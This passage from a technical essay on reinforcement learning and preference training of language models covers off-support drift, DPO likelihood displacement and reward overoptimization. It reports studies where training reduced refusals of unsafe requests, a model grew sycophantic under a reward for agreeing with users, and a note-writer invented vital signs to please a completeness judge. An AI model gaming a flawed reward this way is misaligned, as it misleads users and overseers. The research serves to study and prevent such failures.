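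Other replies accept the measurement but dispute how far the result extends. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also uses large-k pass@k and argues that a suitable sequence of problems can move the limit, much as graded rewards did on the factory puzzles. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that the limit can also move for models that use tools. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search engine and gave each model 64 attempts per question. On 100 questions whose second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model gained five correct answers and lost one. The counts were the same on 100 questions that needed two independent searches.

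Ten gains and two losses are unlikely to be pure chance, which would produce a split at least this uneven about 4 per cent of the time. On 100 mathematics problems not used in training, the same model gained three and lost three, which gives a rough sense of how much results vary by chance. Zhai and colleagues define expansion as solving a problem that the starting model could not solve with unlimited attempts, and 64 failures are far too few to show that. Supervised training on the same questions gained three of the dependent-search questions and lost seven, so training a model to copy solutions does not always increase the number of problems it can solve.

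The pessimistic side also relies on some weak tests. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, and got right after training. Before training, the model could solve all 29 within 64 samples, but its average success rate on them was 23.5 per cent, so the result is weak evidence about rare answers. The paper also finds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

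*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* accepts repeated sampling as the test but disputes how to interpret the results. It treats a problem as beyond a model if the model never solves it in 128 attempts, and it counts a solution built from more reliable steps as a new capability. In its example, more reliable steps raise the success rate on a five-step problem from 0.24 per cent to 17 per cent. With 128 samples, the starting model would probably fail every time, so the problem would count as gained. With 8,192 samples, the starting model would succeed about 20 times, and Wu and colleagues would count the problem as kept.

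## Preferring "No" to "Never" can raise "Yes": how shared parameters move unsampled outputs

Every update changes weights that all outputs share, so it also moves outputs that nobody sampled. A short calculation gives the direction and size of this side effect. Suppose training samples an output y with advantage A(y) and moves the weights by ηA(y)·∇log π(y), where η is the learning rate. For any other output y′, the change in log-probability is approximately

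Δlog π(y′) ≈ ηA(y)·⟨∇log π(y′), ∇log π(y)⟩

The inner product is positive when the two outputs depend on the weights in similar ways. Rewarding y then raises the probability of y′, and punishing y lowers it. When the inner product is negative, these effects reverse. The reward of y′ does not appear in the formula, and y′ can even be a reply to a different prompt.

When every output has its own logit, the inner product for two different outputs is Σπ² − π(y) − π(y′), where Σπ² is the sum of all squared probabilities. This is nearly the same for every very rare y′, so the rare outputs in the earlier calculation rose or fell together. With shared parameters, one rare output can rise quickly while another falls. Off-support drift is a rise of this kind in an output the reference model almost never samples.

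### Three outputs and one parameter

Suppose a policy has three outputs and one parameter θ, which starts at 0. The logits are θ for output A, 0 for B and 3θ − 14 for C. The multipliers of θ (1, 0 and 3) are the outputs' features, so raising θ raises C's logit three times as fast as A's. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0.

The gradient of an output's log-probability is its feature minus the policy's average feature. At the start the average is 0.5, so the gradients are 0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and 2.5 for C. Sampling A with an advantage of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1 raises θ by 0.025. This raises the probability of A by about 1.3 per cent of its value and that of C by about 6.4 per cent. Sampling B with an advantage of −0.5 raises θ by the same amount, so it also makes C more likely.

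| θ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.00004% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 97.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 87.9% | 0.2% | 11.9% |
| 7 | 50% | 0.05% | 50% |

If C never receives a score, the exact reward gradient takes θ to 5 in about 160 units of training time, measured as in the two-output calculation. An output that started at C's probability but had its own logit would take about 2.4 million units to become common, even if it were the only correct output.

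Sampling would eventually produce C. With groups of eight and a learning rate of 0.1, the expected number of C's reaches one after roughly 3,700 rollouts. By then C's probability is about one in 1,100, more than 2,000 times its starting value. The same number of rollouts from the reference model would have about a 0.15 per cent chance of including C.

### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

Some training never scores C because it uses a fixed dataset. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor fresh samples. Each prompt comes with a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, and the method assumes that a person prefers y⁺ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)). It then replaces each reward with the expression that the exponential tilt implies, β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. The constants cancel, which leaves the loss

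−log σ(β·log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β·log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)))

Each update moves the weights along ∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻), as if training had sampled both replies and given them equal and opposite advantages. If the dataset prefers A to B in the three-output example, this difference is 1 at every θ, so θ keeps rising. The probability of A peaks at about 98 per cent near θ = 4.4, then falls to 50 per cent at θ = 7 and 0.25 per cent at θ = 10. The loss falls throughout because the ratio of A's probability to B's keeps rising.

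Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call such a fall in the preferred reply's probability "likelihood displacement". They gave the clearest early demonstration that the lost probability can go to replies with the opposite meaning. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree in one token. They first trained each model to give the preferred answer, then applied DPO to a single prompt with a single pair of answers.

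When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" likewise raised the probabilities of "No" and "Never". The drop in the preferred answer's probability was sometimes harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

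The geometry of the model's last layer can explain this. The model represents the text so far as a hidden vector, and a token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Each token's logit therefore changes in proportion to the inner product of its vector with that difference.

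Suppose token vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for how plain the answer is. Let "No" be (−1, 1), "Never" (−2, 0) and "Yes" (1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is then (1, 1), whose inner product is 0 with "No", −2 with "Never" and 2 with "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains most. The subtraction removes the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share and leaves a direction that points towards agreement.

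### Refusals that became less common

Razin and colleagues found the same effect when they trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, they generated two replies from the model itself and labelled refusals as preferred. When both replies were refusals, or neither was, they used a separate reward model to pick the preferred one. The models already tended to refuse before this training, so both replies were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the requests.

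DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain these drops.

To predict which pairs cause displacement, the researchers derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of the hidden vectors that the model produces while reading the preferred and rejected replies. The score is

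⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

By the gradient formula, an update on one pair lowers the preferred reply's probability when that reply's gradient has a larger inner product with the rejected reply's gradient than with itself. The score has the same form but uses hidden vectors in place of gradients, so computing it takes only one pass through the data.

Razin and colleagues tested the score on sets of 512 pairs taken from five points in its range. On UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, sets with higher scores always led to larger falls in the probability of the preferred replies. Edit distance between the two replies did not predict the falls. In the refusal experiment, they kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length. Refusal rates then rose, and by more than when they kept all the data and added supervised training on the preferred replies. This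 filter discards most of the dataset, but the problem returned when they kept more than about 15 per cent.

The CHES score predicts that a preferred reply will lose probability, but it doesn't predict which replies will gain it. The refusal result shows that preference training can move probability in the wrong direction. But Llama already complied with about a quarter of the requests before training, so the result is weak evidence about very rare outputs and doesn't show that training can make a one-in-a-million reply common.

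### What the preference loss leaves open

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tracked outputs missing from the data in a smaller experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They built a decision tree with three possible actions at each step, so that a path through it resembles a reply written token by token. They trained a small recurrent network on one preferred path, then applied DPO to a single comparison between that path and another. Both paths lost probability during DPO, while some paths absent from the data gained a substantial share. Two related preference losses had the same effect.

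Their simplest example has three replies and two contradictory labels, one ranking y₁ above y₂ and the other ranking y₂ above y₁. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, any policy that does the same minimizes the loss. The two replies can have probability one half each, or almost none while y₃ has the rest, because the loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of y₁'s probability to y₂'s.

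This can happen even without contradictory labels. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider a dataset in which each reply appears in only one pair. They prove that a policy can approach the lowest possible loss by pushing the probability of every rejected reply toward zero, as long as each preferred reply keeps some non-zero probability. Nearly all the probability can then go to replies that appear nowhere in the data. Changing β affects how quickly training approaches such a policy but does not rule it out.

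Their proof assumes that every reply has its own parameter, and in that setting DPO on a single pair would not cause displacement. The update raises the preferred reply's logit, lowers the rejected one's and leaves all others unchanged, so the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to every alternative. The loss therefore permits displacement, but training leads to it because parameters are shared.

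Later measurements on language models fit this account but don't establish where the probability goes. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over 1 per cent of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, both preferred and rejected replies became less likely. But any particular long reply has a tiny probability to begin with, so its decline frees almost no probability for other replies. The drift matters only if similar replies decline too, which Cho and colleagues consider likely but did not measure.

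Rafailov and colleagues also used GPT-4 to judge the quality of summaries throughout preference training. With a weak penalty, models with 6.9 billion parameters often wrote their best summaries after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse while moving further from the reference model. This is consistent with harmful drift but does not show which outputs were responsible.

Cho and colleagues correct the loss by replacing π(y⁻), the probability of the rejected reply, with the mixture λπ(y⁻) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻), with λ between 0 and 1. The mixture cannot fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻), which limits how much suppressing the rejected reply can reduce the loss. If there is only one pair and the loss falls at every step, the preferred reply keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability. At λ = 0.5, the method scored 27.15 on an instruction-following test, compared with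 25.25 for DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 74.28 and 72.73. These are single runs, and the test does not measure drift directly.

Fisch and colleagues instead train the policy to match the differences between a reward model's scores. Those differences are finite, so the loss does not favor pushing a rejected reply's probability all the way to zero. The method did about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data. Unlike DPO, however, it needs a reliable reward model.

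A third correction relies on agreement between models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several policies on separate parts of the data and weights each reply by the lowest probability any of them gives it, after a correction for scale. If three policies give a reply a probability of 0.2 and a fourth gives it one in a million, the reply stays rare. The method improved on DPO in models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. It should remove drift that differs between the policies, but policies that start from the same reference model share its features and may drift in the same direction. The proof doesn't cover this because it treats replies as separate entries in a table.

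### When a drifted output receives a score

Reward training on fresh samples has a correction that training on a fixed dataset lacks. In the three-output example, C eventually appears in a rollout and receives a score. If that score is 0, the exact reward gradient stops pushing θ upward at about 4.4, when C's probability is 0.6 per cent. If the score is 0.9, the gradient stops pushing θ upward when C's probability reaches 2.8 per cent. But if C scores 1, the same as A, and there is no penalty, θ keeps rising and C replaces A.

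If A and C earn equal rewards, the exponential tilt instead preserves the reference model's ratio of C to A, which is e⁻¹⁴, so C's probability stays below one in a million. At θ = 7, where the policy gives A and C equal probabilities, C's log-ratio to the reference model exceeds A's by 14. With β = 0.04, C incurs an extra penalty of 14 × 0.04 = 0.56, so it can remain more common than A only if its reward is more than 0.56 higher. That is impossible when rewards are only 0 or 1 and A already earns 1, but a learned reward model can give C such a score by mistake. At β = 0.001, any advantage above 0.014 would be enough.

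A policy with one parameter can't match the tilt exactly, because suppressing B requires a large θ and suppressing C requires a small one. With equal rewards for A and C and β = 0.04, the best θ still gives C a probability of about 1 per cent. Real networks have far more freedom, but the example shows that even perfect optimisation can leave some drift when outputs share parameters.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, tested what happens to equally rewarded outputs in trained networks. They trained small transformers to predict sequences from a random process with hidden states. During reward training, the model chose one token at certain points in a sequence. The tokens came in classes of two, and the reward depended only on the class, so both tokens in a class always earned the same reward. The reference model preferred one or the other depending on the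 preceding sequence.

The tilt would preserve those preferences exactly. To check, the researchers compared the two tokens' log-odds across many sequences, before and after training. A slope of 1 between the old and new log-odds means that training preserved the preferences. Twelve GRPO runs with β = 0.04 ended with slopes between 0.96 and 1.00.

Without the penalty, all 48 runs with the same task collapsed. Slopes ended between 0.39 and 0.51 in the half that used GRPO, and between 0.11 and 0.16 in the half that used the exact gradient. Within a class, these policies largely settled on one token whatever the preceding sequence. Since the exact gradient produced an even more complete collapse, sampling noise was not the cause. Training only the last layer produced no collapse within 5,000 steps, which points to changes in the shared internal representation.

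Repeated runs from the same starting model nearly always settled on the same token. In four of the nine combinations of model and class, this was not the token that the reference model preferred on average, so the drift did not simply strengthen the more common output. A slight asymmetry in the network, unrelated to the reward, grew until it determined which token the runs settled on.

Shared parameters also helped the penalty reverse such a collapse. When each sequence has its own parameters, the penalty pulls the policy back towards a nearly vanished token only very weakly, for the same reason as in the two-output calculation. With shared parameters, the penalty on sequences where the reference model strongly favoured that token pulls the whole policy back.

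Language models drifted differently. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base a similar task with six letters in three classes. Without a penalty, the log-odds between tied letters grew ten- to twentyfold. A fifteenfold increase would turn a preference of 70 to 30 into one of about 330,000 to 1. With β of at least 0.3, the log-odds returned to within 8 per cent of their original values in 1,000 steps. At β = 0.04, they first grew six- to ninefold. In the one run that the researchers continued, the log-odds took between 4,000 and 10,000 steps to return, so a shorter run could end far from the tilt even with the penalty.

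These experiments concern single tokens in artificial sequences, and the tied tokens were not especially rare at the start. But they show that scoring fresh samples cannot correct a drift between outputs with the same score. In the language models, the less favoured letters became rare, which reduced variety.

### A teacher that scores every token

In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient formula directly in language models. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes replies and a teacher model scores every token. A token's advantage is its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student. Training therefore uses fresh samples and gives feedback much more often than an outcome reward does.

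An update on a batch changes the log-probability of a sampled token i by approximately

ηAᵢ‖hᵢ‖² + η·Σ_{j≠i} Aⱼ⟨hᵢ, hⱼ⟩

where hᵢ is the gradient of that token's log-probability. The first term is the effect of the token's own advantage, and the sum collects the effects of all other positions. When an update included only one position, the token moved in the direction of its own advantage nearly every time. In full updates it did so only about half the time, no more often than a coin toss would predict. The formula's predictions closely matched the measured changes. Removing single positions from the update confirmed the stronger individual effects.

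The advantages could still have had an influence. Suppose a token's own advantage contributes 1 unit per step, while other positions contribute a random amount, typically 10 units in either direction. The token would move the right way in only 54 per cent of steps. Over 1,000 steps, its own contribution would add up to 1,000 units and the random ones to about 316. Effects from other positions do lasting damage when they consistently push in the same direction.

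In one pair of models, the student and the teacher used different tokens to end a reply. The teacher gave the student's ending token a very low probability, so training suppressed it. The student almost never sampled the teacher's ending token, so it could not learn to use it. After 200 steps, 95 per cent of rollouts ran to the length limit, and many had become repetitive. The same student was also trained with a different teacher. In a sample of 200 positions taken after 100 steps of that training, a single ending token accounted for 32 per cent of the total influence on other positions.

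When Zhang and colleagues treated the two ending tokens as equivalent, the share of rollouts reaching the limit fell to 25 per cent. Ignoring the gradient wherever the student sampled an ending token had the same effect. So the mismatch caused the failure, but the test doesn't separate the influence on other positions from the direct effect of suppressing the ending token, which would make replies long by itself.

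The teacher's scores did not correct the repetition either, because the teacher often repeated itself too when it continued a reply that had begun to repeat itself. At those points it largely agreed with the student. A drifted output can be sampled and scored at every step and still go uncorrected if the scorer is unreliable there. Most mismatches did not cause this kind of harm. When the researchers heavily penalized each of five ordinary tokens in separate runs, the student stopped using the token, switched to acceptable alternatives and lost only a little accuracy.

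### When the same effect helps

Harmful drift and helpful generalisation follow the same formula. Shared weights also explain how a model in the text games learned to switch tools on a rule where it had never tried switching. If C in the three-output example were the correct answer to a harder prompt, its rise would be just as helpful, because the first success would come within a few thousand rollouts instead of a few million.

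Whether a rise in an unsampled output's probability helps depends on what that output has in common with the rewarded ones. The factory programs shared the tape-scanning method that made them correct. With "No" and "Never", the shared negative meaning cancelled out of the update, and what remained favoured "Yes". The size of the inner product alone does not distinguish these cases, so a correction that only reduced gradient overlap would also reduce useful transfer.

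The KL penalty is more selective when outputs are scored. With β = 0.04, it keeps C rare if A is an equally good answer to the same prompt. If C is the only correct answer to a different prompt, the tilt multiplies its odds by e²⁵, so the penalty allows it to become common. But training usually computes rewards and penalties only on the training prompts. On other prompts, an unsampled output that becomes more likely can stay that way, whether the change is an improvement or a fault, unless training updates happen to reverse it.

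## Reweighting 8,192 reference responses: the tilt without drift

A policy can come to favour a bad output because the reward overrates it, or because updates on other outputs changed the weights they share. Applying the exponential tilt without training a policy isolates the first cause. The procedure draws a pool of S responses to a prompt from the reference model, scores each one and gives response i the weight

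w_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

Choosing a response with these probabilities approximates a draw from the tilt. The formula leaves out π_ref because likely responses already appear in the pool more often.

Reweighting does not change any network, so it cannot cause drift. Two responses with equal rewards keep equal weights, no matter how many other responses the procedure scores. If the chosen responses are bad, the cause is the reward or random sampling.

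### What a pool can reach

An output absent from the pool gets no weight. The chance that an output y appears in the pool is at most S·π_ref(y), so reweighting can multiply its probability by at most S, whatever its reward. In the two-output example, the exact tilt gives the rare output a probability of 98.6 per cent, but a pool of 8,192 gives it at most 0.0008 per cent.

The size of the pool also limits how far the weights can move from uniform. For S responses, the KL divergence of the weights from uniform is log S − H(w), where H(w) = −Σ w_i·log w_i is the entropy of the weights. Entropy is never negative, so the divergence is at most log S, which it reaches when one response has all the weight. For 8,192 responses, this maximum is about 9.0 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), while the exact tilt in the two-output example is about 20 nats from the reference model.

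*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that this procedure converges to the exact tilt as the pool grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/S. At β = 0.04 and S = 8,192, this bound is about 2.2 million nats, too large to be useful. With the same pool, the bound falls below 0.1 nats only when β is at least about 0.12.

### Picking the best of N

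Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It is the limit of pool reweighting as β approaches zero. When no two outputs have the same reward, best-of-N multiplies an output's probability by N·F^(N−1), where F is the share of the reference distribution that scores no higher than the output. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses this formula to compare best-of-N with the tilt. Since F^(N−1) = exp((N−1)·log F), best-of-N is exactly the tilt for a different reward, log F, with 1/β = N − 1.

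Best-of-N depends only on how the responses rank by reward. If the best response in the pool has a reward 0.01 higher than the second best, best-of-N over the whole pool always returns it. Tilting at β = 0.04 gives it only 1.28 times the weight of the second-best response.

The two methods can still behave alike with enough samples. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-N approaches the ideal KL-constrained solution for a simplified kind of sequence if N grows exponentially with sequence length. For 200 tokens at 0.1 nats per token, N would be about 485 million.

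Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic comparison between best-of-N and reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward, the trusted score for checking another reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

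The gold reward first rose and then fell. The fitted curves were d(a − bd) for best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and the constants a and b differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a similar gold reward. Best-of-N stays within log N of the starting policy, while each reinforcement learning step builds on the last. Gao and colleagues point out that changes unrelated to the reward also add to the divergence, so drift could explain some of the difference, although their experiment did not measure this. At equal proxy reward, the two methods' results were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. A KL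 penalty did not improve gold reward at a given divergence and acted like early stopping, but Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence of best-of-N as log N − (N−1)/N, but *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that newer proofs show this is only an upper bound. The error can be large when outputs tie. In the two-output example with N = 8,192, the formula gives 8.0 nats, but the true divergence is about 0.00007. Rafailov and colleagues later found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

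### More comparisons, slowly growing gains

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how the gold reward depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied this relationship using best-of-N and pool reweighting. Their gold reward was a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts. For each prompt, they sampled 8,192 responses from a fixed model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

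For each proxy, the researchers varied N or β and recorded the highest average gold reward. This peak grew roughly as a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. With the smallest proxy, the curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation for best-of-N and 99.1 per cent for tilting. The same form fitted both methods for the larger proxies too. It also fitted, though less closely, when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

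Growth is so slow under this formula that repeating the gain from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would require increasing the number to about 1.2 billion. A curve in log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well and would require only 150 million. The square-root form fits the larger proxies better, but with ten fitted points per setting, these extrapolations could be far off.

Aouad and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the curve. They assume that the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They then prove that the average gain over the reference model is at most

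σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a prompt. The term in K follows from the tilt itself. For normal rewards, tilting raises the mean by σ²/β at a KL cost of σ²/(2β²), so K nats buy a gain of σ√(2K). The other term comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of n normal draws is about σ√(2·log n) above average.

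On this account, the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A larger divergence selects on differences that the comparisons cannot support. The cap of 9.0 nats limits the gain to about 4.2 standard deviations even with a perfect reward model.

The experiment does not directly test this explanation. In the theory, a comparison provides no information about responses outside it, whereas the proxies scored new responses to new prompts. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the gain may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. Because the researchers recorded only the peak for each proxy, the law describes the best place to stop but doesn't measure the damage from going further.

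### One overrated response

Overrating a response by Δ multiplies its weight by exp(Δ/β) before rescaling. For Δ = 0.5 and β = 0.04, the factor is e^12.5, or about 270,000. If a reward model scores one bad response 0.5 above 8,191 equally good ones, the bad response gets 97 per cent of the weight, and if it scores it 0.36 above them, the bad response still gets about half.

Dandapanthula and colleagues computed an exact tilt that shows this effect in a language model. Qwen3.8-27B answered 58 trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. It could choose only between that answer and the right one, so neither sampling nor drift affected the result. Before tilting, it was wrong 3.1 per cent of the time. The same model judged the answers, with instructions to reward agreement with the user. Tilting towards this reward raised the error rate to 6.4 per cent at β = 1, 37.7 per cent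 at β = 0.25 and 89.5 per cent at β = 0.125.

A pool can protect against such errors when the overrated outputs are rare. Suppose one kind of bad response has a total probability of 1 in 100,000 and scores 0.5 above all the others. At β = 0.04, the exact tilt produces it 73 per cent of the time. A pool of 8,192 contains an example only 7.9 per cent of the time, so reweighting produces it about 7.6 per cent of the time on average. The protection is uneven, because reweighting selects the bad response almost every time for the few prompts whose pools contain it.

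The pool can miss a rare bad answer just as it can miss a rare good one. If the reward of 1 in the two-output example were a mistake, the exact tilt would still make that output common, but sampling would almost certainly miss it. A training run is less protected from such mistakes than a fixed pool, because its later samples come from a changed policy that may produce the output more often.

### Errors with heavy tails

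A mistaken reward that is occasionally enormous can do harm even under a strict limit on KL divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the measured reward into the true reward V and an error X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. They prove that when the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can reach any average measured reward, however high, with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes.

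For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t above 1. Raising the probability of rewards above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ adds about 15 to the average. The KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats, because 99.999 per cent of the policy's outputs come from essentially the same distribution as before. If the extreme rewards are errors and the true reward is light-tailed, the policy gains almost no true reward. With an exponential tail, e^(−t), raising the probability of rewards above a million to 10⁻⁵ would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

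For a heavy-tailed reward, the exponential tilt does not exist because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite. A language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its rewards can only resemble a heavy-tailed distribution over some range. The limiting result also cannot hold for any reward with an upper bound. But a bounded error can still dominate when β is small, as the factor of 270,000 shows.

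The theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. In the example, the policy relies on outputs with a total reference probability of 10⁻¹⁸. The highest reward in a pool of 8,192 reference responses would typically be around 20, far below a million.

They also prove that if the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true reward V, and V is unbounded, the tilt's average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Because exp((V + X)/β) factors into exp(V/β)·exp(X/β), independence means the tilt changes the distribution of V exactly as it would if there were no error.

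Selecting for very high measured reward can fail to raise the average true reward, even when the error averages zero at each level of true reward. In one example, the true reward V has a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Outputs with very high measured rewards are then mostly mediocre ones with large errors, so their average true reward returns to zero.

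Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, including the one for 16,000 texts from a chat model, which is the most relevant case. But a sample of that size gives little information about outputs rarer than about 1 in 5,000, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under the chat model. A policy that used it in 1 per cent of replies would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would be only 0.02 higher.

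If real reward models have light tails, their errors must be dangerous for some other reason. Kwa and colleagues suggest that gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the error depends on the true reward. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores, for instance, will make its largest errors on answers that are too long.

### Choosing which outputs to label

One remedy is to correct the reward on the outputs that optimisation is likely to favour. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that developers have a judge that is easy to run and can obtain the true reward for a limited number of outputs. The developers use those true rewards to correct the judge, then optimise against the corrected version. If the outputs with true rewards are sampled from the reference model, they will seldom include the rare ones that the judge overrates.

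The proposed method, envelope sampling, starts with a set of rewards close to the judge's, each with its own exponential tilt. To build the envelope, it takes each output's highest probability under any of these tilts and rescales the results to sum to one. Sampling from the envelope minimises the worst-case ratio of an output's probability under any of the tilts to its chance of being labelled. This ratio and the corrected judge's remaining error together bound how far the final policy can fall short of the best one.

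The guarantee assumes that optimisation produces an exact tilt and that both the true reward and the corrected judge belong to the set. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot verify the second assumption. Under these assumptions, the envelope multiplies each output's probability under the judge's tilt by a factor between 1 and exp(D/β), where D is the largest assumed range of the judge's error. The factor is larger for outputs that are less likely under that tilt.

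In their toy case, 1,000 bad varieties have a combined probability of 1 per cent. About 20,000 labelled samples from the envelope cover every variety with 95 per cent probability, whereas 186,000 from the reference model leave at least 12 unlabelled with the same probability. If the judge scores those 12 varieties 0.5 above the good output, they receive 97 per cent of the probability in the tilted distribution at β = 0.04.

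On the trivia questions at β = 0.25, 256 labels from the reference model reduced the error rate only from 37.7 to 33.5 per cent. Using 256 labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1 per cent, below the original model's 3.1.

The method was also tested on a model that wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. Another language model stood in for a physician and supplied the true reward. A further model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the note-writer was trained with DPO. The share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6 to 19.8 per cent when the labelled notes came from the reference model, but ended at 1.0 per cent when they came from the envelope.

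Much of this benefit came from labelling outputs of a model already trained against the judge. In a comparison after half as much training, this simpler method left one severe case in 192 notes, compared with four for the envelope and 29 for the reference model. The extra weighting helped more in a simulation where the judge overrated four bad outputs to different degrees. The judge's tilt concentrated on the most overrated output, so labels from the tilt left the other three largely uncorrected, while the envelope reached all four.

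Sampling from the envelope can take many draws, because the direct method draws outputs from the judge's tilt and rejects most of the common ones. It would need about 240,000 draws per output kept in one version of a five-output simulation, and about 13 million in another. For the clinical notes, the researchers chose settings meant to keep 80 per cent of draws, which also kept the envelope close to the model trained against the judge. If that model's training never reached an overrated output, the envelope samples are unlikely to include it either.

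## Summarisation and chat policies that leave their reward model's training data

A reward model scoring a fixed pool of reference responses mostly scores outputs like those it was trained on. But a policy keeps changing during training, partly because updates on some outputs also change the probabilities of others. The reward model therefore increasingly scores summaries and chat replies unlike any in its training data, and its errors affect the next policy update.

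### Scores beyond the labelled range

In the standard procedure, both replies in each labelled pair come from the starting policy. The reward model is trained only on these replies, so its scores for any others depend on how it generalises from them.

Suppose a summary of L words has a true quality of 1 − ((L − 50)/50)², which is highest at 50 words. The starting policy writes summaries of 20 to 40 words, and the reward model is a straight line through the true qualities at 20 and 40 words. The line rises by 0.016 per word and stays within 0.04 of the true quality over that range. For a summary of 100 words, it predicts 1.92, while the true quality is 0.

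Testing the reward model on summaries from the starting policy would not reveal these errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls them decision-dependent, because optimising the policy changes which outputs the reward model has to extrapolate to.

### How overestimates grow

Suppose drift has raised the probability of an unfamiliar kind of output from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1 per cent. This output is as good as the familiar ones, but the reward model overrates it by 0.5. When it appears in a group of rollouts, it scores above the group's mean and gets a positive advantage. The update makes it more likely, so it appears in more groups and is reinforced more often. With exact gradients and no penalty, it makes up half of all outputs after about 2,000 units of training time. Without the drift, reaching half would have taken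 about two billion units.

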